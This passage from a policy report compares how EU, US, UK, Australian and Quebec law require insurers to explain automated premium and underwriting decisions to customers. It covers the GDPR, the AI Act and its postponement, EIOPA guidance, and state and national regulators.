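Suppose the customer with the €450 household premium asks the insurer to explain it, and the Article 22 test is met. The insurer might reply:

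> Our system calculated your premium from your address, age and claims history, using recognised actuarial methods that give each factor an appropriate weight. The details are confidential.

This answer would probably fail. The customer learns the types of data but not what the insurer recorded, and "appropriate weight" is no more informative than the "equal weighting" that CK was told about. Adding the logarithmic formula behind the tariff would not help most customers. A better answer would be:

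> Our software set your premium at €450 without review by an employee. It used three facts about you: your address, your age (24) and a water damage claim in March 2025, which we found in an industry register. All three raised the price. You would pay €360 without the claim, €375 if you were in our reference age group, or €300 if you lived in our reference zone. Each of these prices assumes that the other two facts stay the same. You cannot add the savings together, because the factors are multiplied. The claim will stop affecting your price in March 2028. If any of these facts is wrong, or you disagree with the price, you can ask an underwriter to review it.

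The customer can now check the claim, see how much it costs them and decide whether to contest it. The insurer has disclosed three multipliers but not the rest of its tariff. A court might accept a shorter answer, since the judgment does not require a separate figure for every factor.

The answer also has to be complete. Suppose the insurer raises the premium from €450 to €495 at renewal because its software predicts that the customer will stay. If it sends the same explanation with only the figures updated, every sentence about zone, age and the claim may be true, but the customer will not learn why they are paying an extra €45, and the insurer will not have described the principles it actually applied.

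However, lawyers disagree about whether an ordinary household quote meets the Article 22 test. If it does not, the insurer may owe the customer only a copy of the data. The customer would then see the March 2025 claim and could correct a mistake in it, but would not see that it added €90 to the quote. The right to an explanation is more secure when a rule engine refuses someone life cover.

A customer may also have to ask two companies for an explanation. In CK's case, the phone operator refused the contract, but the credit agency had to explain the assessment. If an insurer draws strongly on a score it bought from another company, that company probably has to explain the score, while the insurer can explain only how it used the score.

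### High-risk insurance systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for particular uses of AI. Its strictest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists most categories of these systems, and point 5(c) covers those intended for "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons" in life and health insurance.

| Article of the AI Act | What it requires | Who receives the information |
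|---|---|---|
| 13 | Instructions on the system's purpose, accuracy and limits | The insurer, from the system's supplier |
| 26(11) | Notice that a high-risk system makes or helps to make the decision | The customer |
| 27 | Assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights | The supervising authority |
| 86 | Explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | A customer who asks |

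Article 13 matters to customers indirectly, because an insurer that buys a system can explain its results only if it understands them. An insurer that develops its own system has the duties of both supplier and user. Article 27 requires an insurer to consider, before first using a system, who the system could harm, how people will oversee it and what the insurer will do if something goes wrong. The insurer must report the results to the authority, but the Act gives customers no right to read them.

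Article 86 of the AI Act is the closest equivalent to Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. It applies to decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it does not require the decision to be solely automated. For example, an underwriter might refuse life cover to someone with diabetes after considering an AI system's risk score. If the underwriter was genuinely free to disagree with the score, the refusal does not meet the test in Article 22 of the GDPR, but the applicant could still use Article 86 to ask what part the score played and what the main reasons for the refusal were.

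Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* describes the right to an explanation as cumulative with the GDPR. This is only partly accurate, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Applicants refused by software alone would therefore mainly rely on the GDPR, while those refused by a person using software would mainly rely on the AI Act. This could make it hard for applicants to choose the right article, because they would need to know how much the underwriter relied on the software's score.

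### Which insurance lies outside the high-risk category

Most of the examples so far, including the household premium and the burst pipe, fall outside point 5(c). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, set out which systems the Commission would treat as covered by that point.

| Use of AI | High-risk under point 5(c), according to the draft |
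|---|---|
| Underwriting or pricing of life and health insurance | Yes |
| The same for accident, sickness, long-term care and credit life insurance, and personal pensions | Yes |
| Underwriting or pricing of car and home insurance | No |
| Claims handling, including health insurance claims | No |
| Designing life insurance products without assessing individuals | No |
| Fraud detection | Only as part of a risk assessment or pricing system |

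In the draft, risk assessment includes decisions to revoke a policy or change its terms as well as decisions on new applications. Human involvement, such as an underwriter approving each result, does not affect the classification. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people, as software that assesses an individual applicant's health and habits almost always does.

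Point 5(c) does not cover claims handling, according to the Commission, because checking whether a claim is valid, or how much to pay, differs from assessing a risk or setting a price. The Commission acknowledges that the result can affect a person's enjoyment of their health insurance. A private European insurer could apparently handle claims with a tool like nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need nursing care, without falling under point 5(c). Such a tool might still be high-risk under point 5(a) if a public authority, or a company acting on its behalf, used it to decide who is eligible for public healthcare.

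Some car insurance decisions may also involve a high-risk system. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. If a car insurer refuses to let a customer pay monthly because of a credit score, the scoring system may be high-risk even though the insurer's pricing model is not.

The draft is not entirely consistent. It suggests that life insurance covers all the classes in an annex to EU insurance law, including policies linked to investment funds, but it also excludes insurance-based investment products, and a fund-linked life policy can be one. The draft's treatment of traditional methods is also unclear, because one example of a high-risk system relies on mortality tables, which actuaries used long before computers.

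*EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) summarises the response of the actuaries' association, which objected to this lack of clarity. The association asked the Commission to confirm that GLMs, mortality tables and similar transparent methods are not AI systems. It also wanted classification to depend on a system's autonomy and the substance of the risk rather than the line of business, and it wanted an actuary's approval to count as meaningful human oversight.

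There is a good case for exempting a short table that anyone can read, but GLMs are not always that simple. If all GLMs were exempt, two people refused life cover for the same reason could have different rights because their insurers used different statistical techniques. Approval by an actuary is also a poor substitute for human review, because an actuary who signs off a tariff has checked how it works for customers in general and has not looked at any individual applicant.

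In an earlier response to EIOPA, the Actuarial Association of Europe (2025) also pointed out that the line-of-business test can miss serious harm. It warned that AI in car or home insurance might affect access to essential services, and that non-life claims systems could have "life-altering financial consequences". A family whose insurer wrongly refuses to rebuild their house may lose more than someone who pays slightly too much for life cover.

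The guidelines were still a draft in August, according to Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Even a final version would be the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and the Court of Justice could disagree with it.

### How the postponement affects Article 86

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a week earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force and postponed most of them. This law is separate from the proposal to amend the GDPR. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the final law set fixed dates, whereas the Commission had planned to link the delay to the readiness of supporting measures. The law also created a legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias, which could help an insurer that needs to know customers' ethnic origin to test its prices for proxy discrimination.

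The amended AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13, 26 and 27, to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III. The postponement does not mention Chapter IX, which contains the right to an explanation (Article 86), so on paper that right has applied since 2 August 2026.

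In practice, customers probably cannot use Article 86 yet. Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, has been postponed, so an insurer can argue that no such system is legally high-risk before December 2027. A customer could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, and that legislators could have postponed Article 86 too when they rewrote the timetable.

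Article 111(2) gives the insurer a stronger argument. It exempts high-risk systems already in use before the new rules apply, unless their design changes significantly on or after that date. The exemption applies to the whole Act except its bans, so it covers Article 86. If the relevant date is 2 December 2027, every system now in use is exempt, and no design change made so far can have ended its exemption.

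The same provision could limit the right for years afterwards. Suppose two life insurers refuse the same applicant in 2028, one using a model introduced in 2026 and unchanged since, the other using a model introduced in January 2028. The applicant could demand an explanation under Article 86 only from the second. Insurers therefore have a reason to introduce systems before the deadline and avoid redesigning them. The exemption may not last long for insurers that revise their models often, but the Act does not specify how large a change must be to count as significant.

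One duty under the AI Act already applies to all lines of insurance. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot that takes the details of a claim, unless this is obvious. It does not require them to disclose whether software will also decide the claim.

### EIOPA's expectations for other systems

EIOPA's August 2025 Opinion covers AI systems in insurance that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. It therefore applies to AI in car and home insurance and in much of claims handling, where the Act requires little.

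EIOPA expects insurers to be able to explain the results of their AI systems meaningfully and to adapt the explanation to the recipient. Supervisors and auditors should be able to get a comprehensive account of how the system works. Customers should know when they are interacting with AI. If they ask, they should also receive a simple, non-technical explanation of how the system influenced a decision that materially affects them. Where relevant, insurers should also tell brokers that a decision is based on AI, so that brokers can meet their own duties to customers.

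This is broader than the GDPR right because it does not require the decision to be solely automated. If a claims handler denies the burst-pipe claim because a language model misread the invoice date, the insurer should explain on request that software extracted the date and that this date led to the denial. The customer could then check the date against the invoice and find the mistake.

EIOPA accepts that insurers cannot fully explain some systems that process text, images or video. Where no suitable alternative exists, insurers may compensate with measures such as better data checks or more human oversight. In the invoice example, the customer needs only the date the language model produced, so nobody needs to understand how the model works. An insurer that uses tools such as LIME or Shapley values to explain a complex model should document the tools' assumptions and limitations.

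Insurers remain responsible for systems they buy. If a supplier invokes intellectual property rights to keep its method secret, the insurer should manage the resulting risk, for example through contract terms or an external audit. Customers must also be able to seek redress for harm, though EIOPA thinks an ordinary complaints procedure would normally be enough.

The Opinion has limited legal force. EIOPA addressed it to national supervisors and states that it creates no new requirements. A supervisor cannot penalise an insurer solely for departing from the Opinion, but it can enforce the insurance laws that the Opinion interprets. Customers can cite the Opinion in a complaint, but it gives them no right to an explanation. From August 2027, two years after publication, EIOPA plans to examine how consistently supervisors are applying it.

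How much an insurer must do also depends on its own assessment of the risk. The factors EIOPA lists include the number of vulnerable customers affected, how independently the system acts, and whether the insurance is compulsory or important for financial inclusion. A car insurance model that prices young drivers should therefore get close attention even though the AI Act does not class it as high-risk. BETTER FINANCE, which represents life insurance policyholders at European level, supported this approach but insisted that every AI system in insurance needs a proper risk assessment.

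The Opinion uses the AI Act's definition of AI, so whether it covers GLMs is also uncertain. The Actuarial Association of Europe asked EIOPA not to apply the same expectations to GLMs as to more complex models. EIOPA replied that existing law requires adequate governance of mathematical models whether or not they count as AI. But the specific expectation that customers can learn how AI influenced a decision may not apply to the GLM behind the €450 premium.

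### Belgium's published criteria

A Belgian law of 4 April 2014 requires insurers to disclose the criteria they use for segmentation, which means treating customers differently in acceptance, price or the extent of cover. *Premium and segmentation*, a page from the Belgian economics ministry (FPS Economy), explains that insurers must publish these criteria on their websites for each type of contract and give clear reasons for using them. The duty covers consumer policies such as car liability, fire, family liability, legal expenses, life and health insurance. Each difference in treatment must also have a legitimate aim and use appropriate and necessary means.

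The resulting documents are short and readable. TVM Belgium (2018), for example, lists the customer's home address, the engine's power in kilowatts and the regular drivers' claims record among its pricing criteria for car liability insurance. Belfius states that it considers claims from the past five years because people with recent claims are statistically more likely to claim again, and warns that this may affect the extent of their cover.

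The Belgian duty applies regardless of whether software made the decision or the effect was significant, so it avoids the disputes about Article 22 and the definition of AI. Journalists and consumer groups can also compare insurers' lists of criteria. If an Italian insurer had been required to publish and justify its use of birthplace as a criterion, drivers would not have needed thousands of test quotes to discover it.

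However, these documents are lists of factors, so they need not show how much each factor adds to the price. They also contain nothing about the individual customer, so they could not replace the explanation that CK was owed. The justifications can also be thin. If the reason given is only "statistically more likely", nobody outside the company can tell without the statistics whether it justifies the size of the surcharge.

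### Access to premium histories in Germany

German private health insurers can raise premiums during a contract, but they must tell the policyholder the decisive reasons. Many policyholders have gone to court to recover increases they consider invalid. To do so, they need to know when their premiums rose and by how much, and some no longer have the letters announcing the increases.

One policyholder used Article 15 of the GDPR to ask his insurer for the dates and amounts of all premium adjustments and tariff changes over more than ten years. A regional court in Leipzig ruled in his favour, but in December 2025 the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) limited this right of access. According to Loschelder's *Nicht alles hat Personenbezug* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, the judges considered tariff information neutral at first. It becomes personal data only if it makes the policyholder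 identifiable, and an effect on that person's insurance contract is not enough. The judges sent the case back to Leipzig to determine whether the requested information met this test.

The ruling is open to criticism. Thousands of people may pay the same premium for a tariff, but a record that a particular customer's premium rose on a particular date belongs to that customer's file, and the insurer can find it only by looking the customer up. German appeal courts had disagreed on the question, and some had accepted this kind of argument, but the Federal Court of Justice considered EU law clear enough to decide without referring the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

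The court also rejected the insurer's argument that the policyholder was misusing a data protection right to prepare a lawsuit over money, holding that his motive did not matter. The right must still belong to the person who uses it. In February 2026 the same court refused to let a Swiss company that buys policyholders' claims use their access rights in its own name (Heuking, *BGH Limits the Use of Article 15 GDPR in Claims Purchases*, 2026).

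The Bundesgerichtshof's *IV ZR 177/22* (2023) accepts that the general duty of good faith in German contract law can also entitle policyholders to information about past premium adjustments if they have an excusable reason for not knowing what they may be owed. A later ruling published in Gesetze Bayern's *Auskunftsanspruch betreffend Prämienanpassungen in der Krankenversicherung* (2023) treats this as an exception and requires policyholders to prove that they no longer have the documents and to explain how they lost them. The Bundesgerichtshof's *VI ZR 15/23* (2024) holds that policyholders generally cannot use Article 15 of the GDPR instead to demand copies of the letters in which the insurer justified the increases.

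The letters need not be very detailed. In *IV ZR 70/25* (2026), the Bundesgerichtshof held that an insurer giving its reasons does not have to state that the underlying change in benefits or mortality is more than temporary. A policyholder could therefore receive a valid explanation and still be unable to judge whether the increase was justified.

The Commission's proposal to amend the GDPR could make access requests less useful in such disputes. It would let companies refuse a request if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Loschelder expects requests made for other legitimate purposes to remain valid. But an insurer facing a repayment claim would have a new ground for refusing, and the policyholder might have to win a dispute about motives before seeing any figures.

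## What other countries require insurers to disclose

In the EU, customers have the strongest right to an explanation when software alone makes the decision. Laws elsewhere require disclosure in other circumstances, such as a bad credit report, a refused application or an insurer's use of outside data. Some of these laws require insurers to inform the customer, while others require them to inform a regulator, which keeps the information confidential.

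| Rule | What triggers it | What the insurer must disclose | Who receives it | What the customer can do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | A worse result because of an outside report | Which agency supplied the report | Customer | Get the report and dispute errors |
| New York circular letter | Use of AI or outside data in underwriting or pricing | Use of AI or outside data, and reasons for adverse decisions | Customer, with test records for the regulator | Ask for the specific data |
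| Colorado insurance regulation | Use of outside consumer data | How the insurer controls its data and models | Regulator | Use the insurer's complaints procedure |
| UK data protection law | A solely automated decision with a significant effect | The decision and, on request, its logic | Customer | Comment, contest, ask for a person |
| Australian contract law | Refusal, cancellation, non-renewal or worse terms for a special risk | Written reasons | Customer who asks in writing | Complain to the ombudsman |
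| Quebec privacy law | Any solely automated decision using personal data | That software decided and, on request, why | Customer | Correct the data, comment to an employee |

### Adverse action notices in the United States

The oldest of these rules applies whether or not a decision is automated. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US federal law of 1970, a company that treats someone worse because of a consumer report must send that person an adverse action notice. Specialised agencies compile these reports, which may contain a person's credit history, past insurance claims or driving data, and sell them for decisions such as lending or insurance. For insurers, adverse actions include refusals, cancellations, higher charges and less favourable terms.

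The notice must name the agency, state that the agency did not make the decision, and tell the customer how to get a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute mistakes in it. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute. Since 2011 the notice must also include any credit score the insurer used, although scores that insurers derive from credit records arguably fall outside the legal definition of a credit score.

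If the household insurer in the earlier example were American and had found the March 2025 water damage claim in an industry register, federal law would require it to send the customer a notice naming the register. A customer who had never had a leak could then get the entry corrected. The notice would not show that the claim had added €90 to the premium. If the insurer had found the claim in its own files, it would not have to send a notice.

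Hill reported in The New York Times in 2024 that the insurance premium of Kenn Dahl, a Chevrolet driver, had risen by 21%. An insurance agent pointed him to the data broker LexisNexis, which sent him a 258-page report with details of 640 trips. Dahl could see what the broker had recorded, but not how an insurer had used his trips to set a price. The Federal Trade Commission later barred General Motors, which had supplied such data, from giving it to consumer reporting agencies for five years.

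Many states require more detail when an insurer uses credit information. Under a widely copied model law, the insurer must describe up to four main factors behind an adverse action, and "poor credit history" is too vague to count. If the customer gets a mistake corrected, the insurer must recalculate the premium.

### When a first quote counts as an increase

In *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a first quote can count as an increase, even though a new customer has no previous premium. It counts as one if the customer would have paid less had the insurer not taken the credit report into account.

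Suppose a car insurer charges $850 to a driver with excellent credit, $1,150 to one with poor credit, and $1,000 if it ignores credit. The insurer must send a notice to the driver who pays $1,150, but not to a driver with middling credit who pays $1,000, even though better credit would have saved that driver $150.

GEICO would have offered Ajene Edo, one of the customers before the Court, the same price if it had treated his credit score as neutral, so it owed him no notice. Safeco had sent no notices to new customers because it believed the law did not cover first quotes. The Court held that Safeco had misread the law, but not recklessly, so it was not liable for a wilful violation.

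The Court could have compared each quote with the insurer's best price, but it objected that insurers would then have to send notices to almost everyone, and that "formalities tend to be ignored". This concern is reasonable, but only the insurer can calculate the baseline the Court chose. With a boosted model, that baseline may not be a single number, because it depends on how the insurer fills in the missing credit score.

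At renewal, whether a customer gets a notice depends on how the new premium compares with the previous one. A customer who pays $1,150 every year because of poor credit therefore gets a notice with the first quote but not at renewals. Customers have little power to enforce the notice requirement, because most courts have read a 2003 amendment as leaving enforcement to government agencies.

### The NAIC's bulletin and examination tool

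US state insurance regulators have mostly tried to supervise AI by examining insurers. In December 2023 the NAIC, their national association, adopted a model bulletin for states to issue. Under the bulletin, each insurer should have a written programme for governing AI, test its systems for errors and unfair discrimination, and oversee its suppliers. The programme should include procedures for telling customers that the insurer uses AI and giving them "appropriate levels of information", but the bulletin does not define that term.

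NAIC (2026) lists Alaska as adopting the bulletin in February 2024, and roughly half the states now have a version. The bulletin explains how regulators apply existing laws on unfair trade practices and corporate governance to AI. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* emphasises that it is not a model law or a regulation. A policyholder therefore cannot sue an insurer merely for ignoring it.

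To check what insurers do, the NAIC drafted an evaluation tool with four sets of questions. According to Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, these cover how much AI the insurer uses, how it governs that AI, the details of its high-risk systems, and the data behind its models. Twelve states, including California, Colorado and Florida, joined a pilot planned for March to September 2026. The NAIC reported that the states were using the tool in examinations of insurers' finances and treatment of customers, and in more general inquiries.

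Insurers have resisted parts of the project, and regulators discussed stating that the governance questions were not intended to create new requirements. In August the working group still planned two rounds of public comment and aimed to adopt a final version at the NAIC's Fall National Meeting. Even a final tool would be optional for state regulators, and insurers would give their answers to examiners.

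The federal government has also challenged state regulation of AI. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* describes an executive order in which President Trump sought a single national framework. Ommen, a state insurance commissioner, replied that preventing states from supervising insurers' AI would harm consumers. The order cannot repeal state insurance laws by itself, and a 1945 federal statute generally leaves insurance regulation to the states.

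### New York's circular letter

New York's Department of Financial Services gave insurers more specific instructions in July 2024, in its Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 on the use of AI and external consumer data in underwriting and pricing. Under the letter, insurers should tell customers whether they use AI and whether they use data about the customer from outside suppliers. They should also tell customers that they can ask which specific data led to the decision.

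In New York, an insurer that makes an adverse decision should give detailed reasons and identify the source of the information behind them. It cannot justify a vague answer by saying that a supplier's algorithm is proprietary. For example, an insurer that refuses life cover because of a risk score it bought should not simply write "insufficient score". The Court of Justice of the European Union expects something similar for automated decisions, but New York's duty applies whether or not the decision is solely automated.

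Under the letter, insurers should also test for disproportionate effects on protected groups before they use a system and regularly afterwards. If they find one, they should look for a legitimate reason and then for a less discriminatory alternative that serves the same purpose. They must keep records of these tests for the department. New York therefore combines explanations for customers with evidence for the regulator. Like the NAIC bulletin, however, the letter interprets existing law, so the department would have to base any penalty on the underlying statutes.

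### Colorado's missing tests

Colorado's SB21-169, adopted in 2021, forbids insurers to use external consumer data, or models based on such data, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics. Discrimination is unfair under the statute only if the data or model correlates with membership in a protected group and leads to disproportionately negative outcomes for that group, beyond what the insurer's losses and costs can reasonably justify.

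Colorado's Division of Insurance first applied the law to life insurers, and its *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended the rules to car and health insurers from 15 October 2025. The regulation covers external data such as credit scores, shopping habits, locations and education level, and, for car insurers, telematics. An insurer that uses such data must keep an inventory of its data sources and models, with their purposes and versions, and make its board or a board committee responsible for overseeing them. The regulation's risk controls cover only race, although the statute also protects other groups.

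Each insurer must submit an annual report of no more than ten pages. An officer must sign it to confirm that the insurer complies; otherwise, the insurer must submit a plan to correct its failings. Life insurers report every December, while car and health insurers filed their first full reports in July 2026. These documents are normally confidential, so customers cannot use them to check how their own insurer behaves.

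The regulation also requires insurers to have procedures for giving customers the information they need "to take meaningful action" after an adverse decision based on external data. This could help a driver whose premium rose because of someone else's court record. But the requirement appears in a list of internal policies and does not specify what a notice must contain or when insurers must send it. Insurers may also use their existing complaints procedures to meet it, and a driver who does not suspect that the insurer used court records may never complain.

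Colorado has not yet adopted the part of its insurance rules most likely to detect unfair discrimination. The Colorado Division of Insurance's 2023 *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* told life insurers how to estimate applicants' race and compare approvals and premiums between groups. A statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approval rates, or 5% in premiums, would lead to further tests of individual data sources.

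The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* explains that life insurers then asked how to report on tests that no rule had defined. The regulator waived that part of the report. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the regulator reissued the waiver on 10 June 2026, and the waiver now covers life, car and health insurance. Five years after SB21-169, an insurer can therefore file a complete report without showing whether its prices discriminate.

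### Colorado's new law on automated decisions

A broader Colorado law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. When automated decision-making technology materially influences an important decision with an adverse outcome for a person, the company must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can also ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable", and for instructions on correcting inaccurate data. The company may withhold trade secrets but must tell the person if it does.

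Insurers avoid most of these requirements because the new law treats an insurer subject to the 2021 statute as compliant in its practice of insurance. If software influences a bank's decision to refuse a loan in January, the customer can demand an explanation under the new law, but a customer refused car insurance with the help of similar software generally cannot. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, include insurers among the sectors that received special accommodations.

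The exemption is presumably meant to spare insurers, which already have their own regime, from having to follow two. That justification would be more persuasive if the older regime gave customers equivalent rights. The exemption also applies to any insurer subject to the 2021 statute, whether or not it complies. Home insurers may qualify even though the current regulation covers only life, car and health insurance.

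The attorney general must adopt detailed rules for the new law by its starting date. The rules were still an interim draft when the department held a public hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses have at least 12 months after publication to comply. The draft kept the January date, although the department said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

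California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), but they do not list insurance among the significant decisions they cover. The newest general rights against automated decisions will therefore do little in either state for someone with a high premium.

### Britain's looser rules and the Consumer Duty

Britain has kept an individual right to information but made automated decisions easier to justify. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR from 5 February 2026. Companies may now rely on any ordinary legal basis for using personal data, including their own legitimate interests, to make solely automated decisions with significant effects. A car insurer, for example, no longer has to show that an automatic refusal is necessary for a contract.

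A British insurer must still tell people about an automated decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Customers can still request "meaningful information about the logic involved". British courts do not have to follow the Court of Justice's 2025 judgment on what that phrase means, because it came after Britain left the EU, but they may take it into account. An insurer that answers such a request with a vague list of factors therefore takes some risk.

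A decision is solely automated under the Act if no person was meaningfully involved in making it. The 1.2-second review does not seem to count as meaningful involvement, but the Act does not list the conditions a review must meet. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts. In June 2025 the data protection regulator announced new guidance on automated decisions, with a statutory code of practice to follow.

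Stricter limits remain for health data and other sensitive information. An insurer that automates life cover decisions for someone with diabetes needs that person's explicit consent. Without it, the decision must be necessary for a contract or required by law, and using the data must also serve a substantial public interest. British law recognises certain insurance purposes as a possible public interest, so an insurer may not need consent.

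The Consumer Duty, which the FCA introduced in July 2023, adds obligations that apply whether or not a decision is automated. Financial firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, offer fair value, and communicate in a way that helps them make informed decisions. Firms must also monitor the results for different groups of customers. The FCA's guidance gives the example of algorithms that embed bias and produce systematically worse outcomes for some groups without an objective justification.

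The Duty does not entitle a customer to know why a premium is £450. An insurer could meet its communication requirements with a clear description of the cover, the price and the customer's options. Customers cannot sue for a breach of the Duty itself, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. The FCA can demand the insurer's monitoring data and act for customers who never complained.

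### What Australian insurers told motorists

In Australia, section 75 of the Insurance Contracts Act 1984 requires an insurer to give written reasons, if the customer asks in writing, when it refuses or cancels cover, declines to renew, or offers worse terms because of a special risk. The customer does not have to prove that software was involved. The right applies much more clearly to a refusal than to an ordinary premium increase, because a price that rises for everyone does not reflect any customer's special risk.

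ASIC's *Road testing transparency in car insurance premiums* (2026) examined what motorists learn without asking. ASIC, the financial regulator, reviewed documents that eight brands with about 72% of the market had sent to 320 customers between September 2024 and September 2025. None of the brands' quotes or renewal notices explained the key factors behind the premium. Six brands gave only generic reasons for a price change at renewal, such as claims and business costs, and the other two gave none.

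Most brands gave more information in a separate guide, but this was usually general too. One brand listed some pricing factors in its guide and then reserved the right to "add to or remove pricing factors from the calculation as we see fit". Even if this warning is accurate, a customer cannot use it to decide whether a recorded claim is wrong or a higher excess would be worthwhile.

ASIC also commissioned a survey of 2,039 motorists. Among those whose premiums had increased, 53% could not recall receiving any reason, 29% recalled a general one and 11% recalled one specific to them or their vehicle. These answers depend on memory, and only 38% of respondents said they read their whole renewal notice. The document review is stronger evidence because it shows that most of the missing explanations were never in the notices.

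Customers can pay more when insurers don't explain how they calculate prices. Of customers facing renewal, 30% contacted their insurer about the price, and 31% of those got a reduction without changing their cover, so about 9% of all customers facing renewal paid less because they asked. Customers who didn't ask might have had less success, since those who did were more than twice as likely to have seen a large increase. Still, a discount with no change in cover suggests that risk alone did not determine the original price.

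Five brands charged 10% to 20% more for paying in instalments, but most of them did not state the extra cost clearly at renewal. In one of the better examples, the front page of a quote showed an annual price of $1,777.36 and an extra cost of $195.41 for paying monthly. An insurer can provide this information without revealing anything about its pricing model.

Even the practices that ASIC praised would not explain an individual premium. They included a step-by-step account of the calculation and a fact sheet on ways to save money, but not the amount that a recent claim had added. In Consumer Action Law Centre's *Government needs to rein in poor insurance pricing practices*, consumer groups supported the call for clearer explanations and also wanted the government to intervene.

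ASIC cannot set premiums, but it can sue insurers that mislead customers. It has sued IAG over loyalty discounts, and RACQ Insurance for allegedly sending half a million misleading comparisons with the previous year's premium. The RACQ case was still pending when ASIC published its review in August.

From 10 December 2026, amendments to Australia's Privacy Act will require companies to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their decision-making software uses and what kinds of significant decisions it makes or substantially supports. The amendments do not give motorists a new right to learn why their premium increased.

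### Quebec's right to reasons and comment

Since September 2023, section 12.1 of Quebec's private-sector privacy law has required a company to tell people when it uses their personal information to make a decision based exclusively on automated processing. The company must tell them by the time it announces the decision, so customers know the decision was automated before they ask for an explanation.

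On request, the company must disclose the personal information it used and "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters" that led to the decision. It must also tell the customer about the right to correct the information. The company must give the customer an opportunity to comment to an employee who can review the decision.

Quebec's rule does not require the decision to have a significant effect. An instant €450 household quote would therefore probably trigger it, though it is debatable whether the same quote meets the EU's Article 22 test. The insurer would have to name the main factors behind the quote, such as zone, age and the recent claim. It is less clear whether "parameters" in Quebec's rule would include the 1.25 multiplier or the €90 the claim adds.

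Quebec's rule covers only decisions based exclusively on automated processing, so, as under Article 22, it is unclear whether it applies to a quote that an agent can discount. Policyholders must have an opportunity to comment to an employee who can review the decision, but the employee need not change it. Quebec's privacy regulator can punish breaches of these duties with administrative penalties of up to C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

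### Telling the customer or reporting to the regulator

Customers are best placed to spot mistakes in the data held about them. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers who pay €400 each on average, and it overcharges 50 of them by €90 because it has recorded other people's claims as theirs. The total overcharge is €4,500, or about 0.1% of its premium income. A regulator that compares average prices with average claims would miss this, but any of the 50 could recognise the false claim if a notice listed it.

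Regulators are better placed than customers to find discrimination across an insurer's whole portfolio. They can demand data that no customer has, compare thousands of decisions, and inspect a model without publishing trade secrets. They can also help people who do not understand a notice or have no time to pursue a complaint. But a confidential report to a regulator does not help a customer correct a record, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether the regulator has examined the report carefully.

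Regulators have enforced the rules more effectively when they investigated a specific practice. In 2025 the FCA reported that about 270,000 British motorists would receive a total of £200 million because insurers had paid too little for stolen or written-off cars. Some insurers had automatically deducted money for assumed wear and tear. Maryland's regulator stopped Allstate's pricing plan after examining a filing that listed individual customers' prices. Colorado's governance reports are much less revealing as long as insurers can leave out the results of discrimination tests.

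## Whether a right to an explanation helps policyholders

A regulator can protect customers who never open a letter, so a duty to explain each decision to the customer needs its own justification. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Insurers' decisions matter greatly to the people they affect.
2. People cannot correct or contest a decision if they cannot see what lies behind it.
3. An explanation enables them to correct or contest it.
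4. The costs of explaining are acceptable.

A refusal of life cover or a denied claim for a flooded house matters much more than a household quote that is €20 too high, so the argument supports a stronger duty to explain refusals and denials than to explain ordinary quotes.

There is good evidence that hidden data can harm people. BEUC's *The Use of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2020), a position paper from the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, describes Dutch insurers that recalculated home premiums from public data on each building's type, age and construction cost. One customer's premium rose by 30%. The insurers often did not visit the homes, and some of the data were demonstrably wrong. A homeowner shown the wrong construction year could have corrected it at once.

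However, that homeowner needed the data more than an explanation, and the GDPR entitles customers to a copy of their data whether or not software made the decision. An explanation is more useful than the copy alone if the file contains hundreds of entries and only one raised the price, or if the data are correct but the insurer weighs them unreasonably.

Some people contest a price successfully without seeing an explanation, like the Australian motorists who got a reduction by asking. Of 1,056 people in ASIC's survey who had not contacted their insurer, 36% thought it would not be worth the effort and 31% thought it would not lower the premium. Only 4% said the information was too unclear to challenge. This suggests that poor explanations are not the main obstacle, although customers who have never received a good explanation may not know what one would let them challenge.

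### Disclosure in return for disclosure

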